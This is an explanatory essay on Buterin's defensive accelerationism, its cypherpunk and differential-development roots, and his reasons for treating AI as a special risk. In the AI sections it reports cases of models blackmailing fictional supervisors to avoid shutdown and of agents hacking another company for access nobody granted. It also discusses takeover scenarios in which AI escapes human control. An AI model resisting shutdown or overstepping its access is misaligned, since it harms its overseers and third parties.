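# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc): its origins and its tenets

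## What is d/acc, and what dispute produced it?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a program for choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want the fastest progress in tools that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, and are less enthusiastic about tools that make harm easier. They also want that protection to work without giving more power to a government, a company or any other central authority.

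Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. He restated it in another essay, *d/acc: one year later*, on 5 January 2025.

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Bitcoin's users rely on one to track who holds what money. Ethereum's users can also run programs on theirs, which is why Buterin calls it a "world computer", a phrase he repeated in a New Year's message (Roberts, 2026). Buterin devised Ethereum in 2013, at the age of 19, and by late 2023 it was the second most valuable blockchain in the world, according to Roberts's *Fortune* column *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (2023). He had therefore worked for a decade on a system that nobody was supposed to control before he joined the argument about AI, and he often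 draws on that experience.

### The argument over AI in 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories argued that AI laboratories were racing to build machines nobody could reliably control. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did.

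Many of the signatories were worried about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. Superintelligence is the standard example of an existential risk, a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Extinction would count, and so would a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the 2025 essay, Buterin names that loss and "doom" as the two outcomes he fears.

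Prominent AI researchers and executives shared this worry. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger and colleagues note that the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever was then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also signed.

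The other side replied on 16 October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which called for faster technological growth through markets. The economists Noah Smith and Robin Hanson responded warmly, while the columnist Ezra Klein responded with hostility. Over the same months, effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement that wants technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible, gained followers online.

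Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Unusually, the board of a non-profit controlled the company and could overrule its investors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back. Many onlookers saw the episode as a clash between caution and speed, and Buterin described it as the same debate acted out in real life. The public record at the time did not fully support that reading, because the directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and did not cite a danger from any particular system.

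Buterin published the 2023 essay ten days after the dismissal. He opened with Andreessen, turned immediately to OpenAI, and later described the company's board as a failed attempt to make AI safe by giving a few people power over it. He also answered the March letter's demand, without naming the letter, by remarking that the AI safety movement's main message to developers seemed to be that they should just stop.

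Roberts presented the essay, which ran to about 10,000 words, as a response to Andreessen that accepts much of the *Manifesto* but disagrees with it about AI. The crypto news outlet Unchained judged it more nuanced than the positions Buterin was reacting to. Roberts's description is accurate but a little narrow, since Buterin spends as much effort on people who would make AI safe by concentrating control over it. His acknowledgments also suggest a broader focus. The people he thanked for comments included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. He also thanked Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

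The dispute explains the essay's timing better than its contents. Buterin had been funding pandemic defense since 2021 and working on cryptography even longer. In late 2023 he gave these projects a common name and offered them to people who were being told to choose between stopping and going as fast as possible.

### Three drawings of the road ahead

Near the top of the 2023 essay Buterin placed three small drawings with captions, which compare ideas about where danger lies.

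The drawing of the anti-technology view shows a traveler with safety behind and dystopia ahead. Anyone who sees the world this way has good reason to stop or turn back. The drawing of the accelerationist view puts dangers behind and utopia ahead, so on this view every delay leaves people exposed to disease and poverty for longer. The drawing of Buterin's own view also puts dangers behind, but the road ahead divides into several paths, some good and some bad.

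If technology can develop in more than one direction, people have to choose a direction as well as a speed, so someone who agrees with Andreessen about the past can disagree with him about what to build next. Stopping would not be safe either, because the dangers people are leaving behind are real.

Buterin's main evidence for those dangers is a chart of life expectancy since 1900. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward show up as dips, but Buterin points out that the rise over the century is much larger than any of them. He supports the claim that people can steer with two environmental examples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it under the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades. In his view, neither improvement would have happened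 by itself.

The chart strongly supports the part of the picture behind the traveler. It is much weaker evidence about what lies ahead, because a catastrophe with no survivors could never appear in the statistics. Buterin does not use it as such evidence, and he gives separate reasons for treating AI as a special case. The third drawing also depends on people being able to tell a good path from a bad one before they are far down it. He concedes that some technologies fall on both sides of the line, such as nuclear physics, which led to weapons that favor the attacker and to power stations that in his view favor neither side. One of the main disagreements among his readers is whether this ambiguity affects only marginal cases, as he thinks, or is a problem for the whole program.

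### The basic concepts

Buterin sorts the paths by the offense-defense balance, which is how easy a given state of technology makes attack compared with protection. The balance can be pictured as a ratio of costs. It favors offense if a thousand dollars' worth of malicious software can do damage that costs a million dollars to prevent, and defense if a cheap lock defeats an expensive set of burglar's tools. Buterin counts as an attack anything people do against the interests of others that those others feel they have to react to. He defines "defense" even more broadly to include protection from nature, so his scheme covers natural viruses as well as hackers.

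He opened the main part of the 2025 essay with an imagined example in which a new virus appears in your city in 2042. Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, imply a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequenced the virus yesterday, and an update that lets pocket air testers detect it is already available. Instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility should be public within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because the buildings they use already filter the air. Two months later the outbreak is over. The filters slowed the virus, and about 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive. Together, these measures were enough that each infection led to fewer than one new infection on average.

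Buterin chose these numbers himself, so the story isn't evidence that such a system would work. It does illustrate his goal, which is for the disease to go away without a lockdown or orders from a central agency.

The vaccine instructions in the story are open source, meaning their makers publish the full design and let anyone inspect, copy and change it. The term comes from software, where the design is the program's source code. The closest equivalent for AI models is open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds to any input. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, so an open-weights model is often less open than open-source software. Publication is also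 hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

In the 2042 story, thousands of devices report what is in the air around them, and their owners would not want those reports to reveal where they had been. Buterin's answer relies partly on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a government has digitally signed your passport data. Your phone can use that data to compute a proof that you hold a passport signed by that government and that it gives your nationality as Indian. A website can check the proof in moments without receiving your name or passport number.

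People already use the method this way. In *Ethereum's biggest gathering came to India for the first time*, Virani describes a discount for Indians at an Ethereum conference in Mumbai. Applicants could prove through an app that they held a valid Aadhaar, India's national identity number, so the organizers never collected thousands of people's identity data, which they might have leaked.

The filtered air in the story is what economists call a public good, because many people can breathe it at once without leaving less for others, and it is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods, since each user can wait for someone else to pay. Much of what Buterin wants to speed up has the same properties, so he cannot simply leave it to the market, and somebody has to fund it deliberately.

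### Balvi

One such funder is Balvi, which grew out of an unexpected gift to Buterin. The makers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him a huge share of their coins without asking, and in 2021 the price shot up. He gave much of the windfall away, and he traces both Balvi and another organization, CryptoRelief, to it. CryptoRelief first paid for emergency help during India's Covid crisis and later turned to building up medical research there. Balvi funds long-shot projects to detect, prevent and treat Covid and other airborne diseases, from cheap air-quality testers to vaccines.

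Balvi requires every project it funds to be open source. Its model is nineteenth-century water engineering, which beat cholera by cleaning up the water supply for everyone, and Buterin hopes that engineers can do the same for indoor air. Balvi was therefore practicing both halves of d/acc before the program had a name, since it funded defense and its open-source rule kept any single owner from controlling the results. It is a fair illustration of what Buterin has in mind, but because the fund began with one man's windfall, it offers little guidance on how to pay for such work on a larger scale.

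### Main statements, 2023–2026

- **27 November 2023:** the 2023 essay.
- **2024:** an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.
- **November 2024:** a one-day d/acc summit at Devcon 7, the Ethereum developers' conference, in Bangkok. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined Robin Hanson and the economist Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).
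- **5 January 2025:** the 2025 essay.
- **10 July 2025:** a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years.
- **February 2026:** a post on combining Ethereum with AI.
- **14 September 2026:** a post on collusion among AI agents, which a Turkish news site covered in *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi* (2026).
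- **3 November 2026:** a keynote at Devcon 8 in Mumbai, which Faridi (2026) reported in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*.
- **28 November 2026:** *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the essayist Scott Alexander.

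## Which earlier ideas does it build on?

Buterin built d/acc from two older sets of ideas. The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and cryptographers who began meeting in California in 1992, wanted software that would protect people from governments and companies. Researchers who studied catastrophic risks wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, an idea they called differential technological development.

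### The cypherpunks

Timothy May (1992), an electronic engineer who had worked at Intel, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that people would soon trade, talk and sign contracts over computer networks without learning one another's legal names. They would judge each other by reputation, which he expected to matter far more than credit ratings did. He also expected governments to find it much harder to tax people, regulate them or keep secrets from them.

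May first handed out the text at a cryptography conference in 1988 and read it at the cypherpunks' founding meeting four years later. He recalled in *Cyphernomicon* that he wrote it quickly and deliberately imitated the *Communist Manifesto*. Some of the ideas came from the cryptographer David Chaum, who had warned in 1985 that computers could work out people's habits and whereabouts from records of ordinary purchases. The tools May named in 1988 included zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin was still promoting 35 years later.

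May granted that many of the state's worries about drug dealers, tax evaders and national security would be valid, and he expected anonymous markets for assassination and extortion, but he said none of this would stop the technology from spreading. When asked what opponents of government intervention should do about it, May (1993) replied that some of his circle expected strong cryptography to weaken the state, and perhaps to bring it down fairly abruptly.

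Eric Hughes, who founded the group with May and John Gilmore, was less apocalyptic. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) defined privacy as the power to choose what you reveal about yourself, and distinguished it from secrecy, which means letting nobody know. A phone that proves its owner's nationality without giving a name fits that definition fairly closely.

Hughes opposed all regulation of cryptography and thought such regulation would fail anyway. In a passage in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, he wrote that the cypherpunks did not much care whether anyone approved of their software, because nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. But he thought people had to adopt these tools together, for the common good, because each person's privacy depends partly on what the people they deal with do.

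The US government did try to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. Its export controls largely failed because code and algorithms are easy to move around, as the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development*. May was right that encryption would spread, but governments still collect taxes.

Buterin placed more hope in a milder forecast from the economist David Friedman's book *Future Imperfect*. In Buterin's summary, Friedman predicted that surveillance would cover more and more of the physical world, while cryptography would keep life online private, perhaps more private than before. By 2023 Buterin no longer thought this compromise would happen on its own. Spam had driven most people to a few large email providers, and websites increasingly demanded logins and blocked visitors who hid their location. He gives this as a reason for his work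 on blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs.

Ethereum applies the cypherpunks' approach to money and contracts. When you buy a painting from a stranger, a middleman usually holds your payment until the painting arrives, and you both have to trust him not to steal it or change his terms. A program on Ethereum can hold the money instead and release it according to rules that you both read in advance. This reduces the trust you need but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to confirm to the program whether the painting arrived.

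### Why cryptography is such an attractive defense

Cryptography is also an extreme example of a technology that favors the defender. A phone can encrypt a file with a key of 128 binary digits in a fraction of a second. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to search through 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about five billion years, on average, to find the right one.

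You can make encryption more secure by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to yours. Few physical defenses work this way. A wall that is twice as thick, for example, costs roughly twice as much to build.

The same file is as safe from a government as from a thief, and its owner does not have to ask anybody for protection. This is close to ideal for people who don't want to depend on a protector.

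In practice, attackers rarely guess keys, because it is much easier to steal one or trick its owner. Many systems also rely on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. Buterin concedes that people lose far more cryptocurrency to theft and accident than he would like. Still, hundreds of billions of dollars' worth has been available to anyone who could break into its owners' wallets, and most of it has not been stolen in over a decade.

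Cryptography shows that strong defense without central control is possible in at least one field. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it by trial and error, but nobody has an equally simple way to double the difficulty of infecting a city. Cryptography's success is therefore not evidence that biology or warfare works the same way, and anyone extending the model needs a separate argument for each field.

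### Defenses before dangers

Sandberg sees the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as forerunners of the idea of preparing the defense before the weapon arrives. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, aiming to make aggressive war impractical.

The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the idea a modern form in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized nanotechnology. He imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and he worried that they might escape or that somebody might build them as weapons. He did not think a country could protect itself by choosing not to develop the technology, because others would still develop it. He proposed that people design "active shields," defensive machines that would work somewhat like an immune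 system, before the dangerous machines existed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the principle "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024). Bostrom advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant working on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, similar to the work Balvi funded two decades later.

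Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues then tried to make the idea useful to governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their first example is low-emission energy technologies, which reduced the harm from fossil fuels because people deliberately advanced them. They propose that funders and regulators could influence the timing of other technologies in the same way. Buterin cites the paper as a good exposition of the principle and reproduces its diagram of the method.

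One of its mechanisms is to delay or halt a technology that increases risk. The others speed something up, and Sandberg, one of the five, illustrates them in his chapter on the subject.

- **Safety technologies** change the risky technology itself. Carbon capture reduces the emissions of a fossil-fuel power plant, for example. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. The armed forces resented the locks, and Sandberg mentions reports that somebody deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.
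- **Defensive technologies** leave the risky technology alone and protect people from it. Sandberg's example is car safety, including seat belts and crumple zones. A crumple zone is arguably part of the car, so the boundary is a little blurry here. The air filters in Buterin's 2042 story are a clearer case, because they would make an engineered virus less dangerous without changing anything in the laboratory that made it.
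- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk. Replacements for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did this. Sandberg also discusses proposals to vaccinate wild animals with engineered viruses that spread from one animal to the next. This would be cheap, but it could go badly wrong, and a delivery method that used no virus might do the same job more safely.

All of these depend on timing. Sandberg argues that if people had developed vaccines before they began long ocean voyages, this would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean voyages, since people in China may have inoculated each other against smallpox centuries before Columbus. Producing enough vaccine for two continents would have been harder.

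A fully developed quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Cryptographers are designing replacements that such a machine could not break, and they hope to have them in place before one is built.

Sandbrink and colleagues became more modest about the idea as they revised the paper. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented it as a "principle" that could still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. In a December 2023 revision, they called it a "consideration" instead, removed the remark about late use, and warned that it could not replace broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also dropped the original name from its title. The method requires predicting a technology's effects and changing the timing of its arrival, which every version of the abstract describes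 as only "sometimes viable".

### Can anyone predict or steer research?

Many critics doubt that people can do either well enough. The mathematician John von Neumann made an early version of this objection in 1955, in a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that nobody can suppress only the harmful ones, and that in the long run only ending all technological progress would work. He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years.

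People have also been poor at predicting the effects of new technology. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist, worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing, and American engineers later translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg gives both examples even though they weaken his own position. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people rarely know enough about a technology when they could influence it most.

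Sandberg accepts much of the objection. He reviews attempts to ban things from margarine to biological weapons, and concludes that none was completely effective. Bans tend to fail when many people want the technology and can develop it cheaply in secret. He also takes seriously what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide.

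He replies that the order still matters. Even if a vaccine and an engineered virus are both bound to arrive eventually, the vaccine is far more useful if it arrives ten years before the virus than ten years after. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Differential technological development*, likewise argues that the principle is compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism.

Sandberg replies that the effects of some technologies are easy to predict. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. The risk of research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible is equally plain. He expects general-purpose technologies to be much harder to predict, because their effects are varied and indirect. Awkwardly for d/acc, which promotes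 encryption, he lists it among the technologies whose overall value people still dispute.

Solar power is his main evidence that people can steer technology. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total volume shipped has doubled, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90%. Early buyers who paid high prices therefore helped make panels cheap for later buyers. Buying early could plausibly also lower the price of air filters and test kits, which factories can mass-produce. The approach is less certain to work where nobody has a working product yet.

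Speeding up a good technology also requires less agreement than stopping a bad one. If 50 laboratories could build something dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A protective technology may need only one willing funder, so it can go ahead even if 49 others wrongly turn it down. Sandberg sees this as a reason to concentrate on acceleration. Balvi, which began with one man's windfall, fits his argument well.

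Recent theoretical work suggests that slowing technology down is harder to get right. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who does not know at first whether a technology is harmful. The regulator lets use expand gradually and adjusts the limit as the results come in, and the delay gives other people time to develop protection. This seems a good answer to the difficulty of predicting harm, provided that the harm shows up while the technology is not yet widely used.

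A fixed ceiling on risk can backfire. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI, including one with such a ceiling. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's baseline, the ceiling increases the probability of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points, although such comparisons depend partly on the modeling conventions. This happens because a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total risk if it lasts much longer. For example, a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over one year, while a 0.5% monthly risk adds up to more than 16% over three years. This is less of a problem for a program that mostly speeds up defenses than for one that relies on slowing threats down.

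### What Buterin combined

Buterin acknowledges these debts. He tells effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, that d/acc is a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He tells libertarians that it is a more pragmatic form of techno-libertarianism. If changing the culture does not work, he would accept some government intervention now, which May would presumably have opposed, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

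Each of the two traditions addresses a question that the other neglects. May foresaw assassination markets but offered no way to decide which technologies are too dangerous to spread. Differential development tries to supply such a test, but it offers much less guidance on who should control the protection. The Mohists taught cities to defend themselves, but they did so to serve a social order that Sandberg calls authoritarian. Sandbrink and colleagues' definition of a defensive technology could still cover a network of air sensors that reported everyone's movements to a ministry.

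Researchers in this tradition have given some attention to who develops a technology. A passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Differential technology development*, lists "by whom" a technology is developed among the things that matter. But Bostrom was mainly interested in safety, and his later "vulnerable world hypothesis" led him to consider much more surveillance and a stronger world government.

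Buterin added control to the criteria for judging technologies. He thinks safety and freedom support each other, and cites Switzerland and the highland societies of Zomia in Southeast Asia as places whose mountains helped them stay free.

Two days after the 2023 essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as a thoughtful account of what it means to take differential development seriously. He also noted that Buterin claims the pursuit of profit alone will not direct technology well enough, but does not specify what changes to markets would help.

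The traditions can also conflict. Hughes valued software that nobody could shut down, which is useful for privacy tools but dangerous if applied to instructions for making a virus. Sandberg wants researchers to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and he expects desktop machines that make DNA to need new safeguards too. Buterin wants people to be able to make vaccines locally from published designs. If the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a pathogen, somebody has to decide what it should be prevented from making, and neither tradition explains how to do that without giving someone central control.

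## Why does an optimist about technology make an exception for AI?

Buterin is uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down. He thinks the gains of the past century were so large that even a decade's delay would have done great harm, and he expects this century's gains to be larger still. He makes an exception for AI because it might kill everyone, might leave people with no important part to play even if they survive, and could help a dictator hold power forever.

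### What a delay costs

Buterin's life-expectancy chart also gives an idea of what people would have lost by waiting. Better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure added decades to the average life. If they had arrived ten years later, many people would have died without them. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year delay means a million people die whom it would have saved.

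Buterin complains that US drug regulators and bioethicists worry too much about a few deaths in a failed trial and too little about the far larger number of people who die waiting for a treatment. His examples include the delays in approving Covid tests and malaria vaccines. Deaths from such delays are easy to ignore because nobody can say who would have lived without them.

Buterin also thinks pessimists have a bad record of prediction. People have predicted since 1798 that a growing population would run out of resources, and the 1970s version helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. Optimists have often expected too little. Computers filled a room in 1945, and even in science-fiction films they usually stayed that size. If biotechnology advances as much in the next 75 years as computers did in the last 75, Buterin thinks the results may surprise almost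 everyone.

Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology down but warns against treating technological progress and human progress as the same thing. Voting and civil rights were among the largest improvements in history, and neither was an invention in the usual sense. People also made progress by giving up asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. We therefore can't tell from the chart how much of the gain came from building new things and how much from restricting or governing them.

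The harm done by delaying technology is also a reason not to slow AI. Buterin says that slowing even one sector is risky because all sectors are so interconnected. Slower AI would presumably mean slower medical research, so he needs strong reasons to treat AI differently.

### Version N and version N+1

Technology has also done a lot of harm, but Buterin argues that version N+1 of a civilization's technology often fixes a problem caused by version N. One of his examples is London, where the Great Smog settled in 1952. The city's air had been even dirtier in the late nineteenth century, when people accepted it as normal, and it has become far cleaner since 1952. Buterin saw a similar improvement in China. When he visited in 2014, there was smog of a kind that researchers thought shortened people's lives by more than five years. By 2020, the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities.

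Buterin insists that cleaner air, the recovery of the ozone layer and cheap solar panels all took deliberate effort. He contrasts this effort with the "techno-capital machine" that Andreessen's *Manifesto* celebrates. Nielsen agrees but asks who will pay for the effort. The makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

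Climate change is the big problem that the next generation of technology has not yet fixed. Buterin cites research suggesting that it could cause a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century. He is hopeful because solar power and batteries are improving quickly, but their success in fixing the problem is still a forecast.

An early reader of the essay pointed out that all the successes were reactions to problems that had existed for years. People could breathe bad air for decades and then clean it up, but if an AI kills everyone quickly, nobody will be left to build a better version.

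Buterin makes an exception for AI because he thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He argues that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the worst climate change would still leave many islands of civilization to rebuild. Some people think humanity would have a second chance even if a hostile AI escaped, because extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns. If they are right, the AI would be only somewhat more capable than the systems people still controlled, and people could use those systems and their much greater resources to defeat it.

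Nielsen has a broader version of the worry. He thinks people usually respond to a threat in proportion to its size, so ways of governing a technology develop along with it. He calls this a governance feedback loop and sees d/acc as an attempt to strengthen it. But he fears that researchers may one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to threaten civilization. The only sensible protection against some of these might be not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

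In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) later made the objection more precise. Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on what else people have built. For instance, a new pathogen is much less dangerous to a population that is already immune, so building the right defenses early would remove some recipes from the list. Other recipes might defeat every possible defense. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, which makes the order in which technologies arrive more important and leaves less time to get it right.

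### A new kind of mind

Buterin makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake ours and have its own aims. People who dismiss fears about AI often compare it to the printing press or the telephone, which many people also opposed. Buterin agrees that those pessimists were wrong on balance, but he thinks AI belongs in a much smaller group of events, which includes the origin of life and the moment when humans surpassed monkeys.

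To explain how this could lead to extinction, he uses instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will often find the same intermediate steps useful. A superintelligent AI whose only goal is to map every star in the galaxy would have a reason to acquire resources, because more telescopes, computers and electricity would help it. It would also have a reason to protect itself, because it can't map anything if someone switches it off. An AI whose only goal is to design better shoes would have the same reasons to do both.

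This AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, because they are using land and energy that it could use for telescopes, and they might try to turn it off. Its designers could try to prevent this by making it care about people, but Buterin says nobody knows how to do that so that it still works in an unexpected situation.

The argument is more convincing about what would be useful to an AI than about what an AI would do. Resources are useful to almost everyone, but most people don't try to conquer the world for them, because trade is easier and safer and because they care about other things. For the argument to end in extinction, an AI must pursue a goal with few limits and be powerful enough to make conquest a good plan.

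There is now some evidence of the behavior on a small scale. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while trying to solve a problem. The agents took access nobody had given them because it was useful for solving the problem, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. Neither case shows that an AI has a lasting goal of its own or could win a fight with humanity.

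Buterin calls the extinction story speculative and advises caution about stories with many steps. If a story has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has only a 33% chance of being true. That is still alarming when the outcome is extinction, and he adds that the arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He concludes that it "seems worth worrying at least a little bit."

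Others think the story is too vague to assess. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years was above 10%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI could easily make a pathogen that would kill everyone, since one step at the wrong temperature or in the wrong order can ruin the process.

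Nielsen accepts that it is reasonable to ask for details of how a superintelligence would cause human extinction, but he sees a paradox in the request. If people can already describe a path to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. This may explain why nobody has offered a convincing account, but people could give the same explanation if the danger were imaginary.

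### What researchers expect

In 2023 Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which, by his account, machine-learning researchers gave an average chance of 5–10% that AI will kill everyone. He compared this with a person's chance of dying from an injury or another non-biological cause.

His summary was too strong. AI Impacts' survey asks about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under the permanent control of machines could therefore give a high probability.

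AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

Between May and June 2026, a newer panel of experts answered a different question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters said fast progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt.

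None of these people can check their estimates against past extinctions, so the surveys are poor evidence about the true probability of extinction, though they are good evidence that worry about AI is common among people who know the field. They also don't show that extinction is researchers' main worry. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

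### Would people become pets?

Buterin also considered the case where the extinction argument is wrong and superintelligent AI is friendly. He asked people to name a story about such a future that they would like to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture series by the Scottish novelist Iain Banks, which describes a rich interstellar civilization of humans and superintelligent AIs called Minds. Its humans are healthy and comfortable, and most choose to live for about 400 years.

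Buterin notes that the Minds make all the important decisions. Even the humans who seem to be heroes are usually carrying out a Mind's plan. He quotes the writer Gavin Leech, who argues that a machine could do better at almost anything the humans attempt. A climber is in danger only if he has asked a Mind not to catch him when he falls. Buterin concludes that even in a friendly world run by superintelligent AI, it is very hard for people to be "anything other than pets."

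Buterin doubts that the seemingly better future in *Star Trek*, where computers obey human crews, could last. A human commander would be less intelligent than the computer and know less, so a civilization that let its computers decide would outcompete one that didn't. The computers might also talk their way out of human control. Buterin compares this to being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He thinks that if you could talk to the child for a long time, you could probably persuade him to sign a paper that sets you free.

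The analogy illustrates why formal authority might not be enough. But it assumes that an AI would want to be free, as a slave does, which is part of what the extinction argument has to prove. A friendly AI might not want that. People could also require many signatures instead of one child's. The argument from competition doesn't depend on what the AI wants, because people might hand over control themselves to avoid losing to a rival.

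Nielsen finds the competition argument plausible but thinks it applies less widely than it seems to. Chess is very competitive and computers are vastly better at it than humans, yet humans still run the game and play for the world championship. But people value chess because other people play it, so the example is less reassuring about war or business, where a side that refuses to use a better decision-maker may lose.

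He also thinks people lost much of their independence long before AI. Large organizations already shape what we do, and few people can change the technology they rely on. Hardly anyone has the skill or time to alter an open-source web browser, for instance, even though everyone is allowed to. On this view, superintelligence would make an existing problem worse, possibly enormously worse.

The answers Buterin collected are better evidence of what people want than of what will happen. Many readers would presumably accept life in the Culture, and Leech suspects that only a few people need to be needed so much that they would give up its comforts. Buterin's objection is partly a judgment about what makes a life good, and it is why he prefers tools that improve human minds to machines that replace them.

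### The emperor is everywhere

Buterin's third reason for caution applies even if AI never has goals of its own. He starts with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away." An emperor couldn't be everywhere or pay attention to everyone, so he had to rely on local officials, who didn't always do what he wanted. This could leave people at the mercy of a local bully, but it also limited the damage a bad emperor could do.

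Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s were possible partly because modern transportation had made distance much less of an obstacle. AI could make the limits of human attention less of an obstacle too. Secret police need people to read letters and listen to telephone calls, but cameras can collect information and AI can interpret it. Governments can already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterward and quietly go after them one by one.

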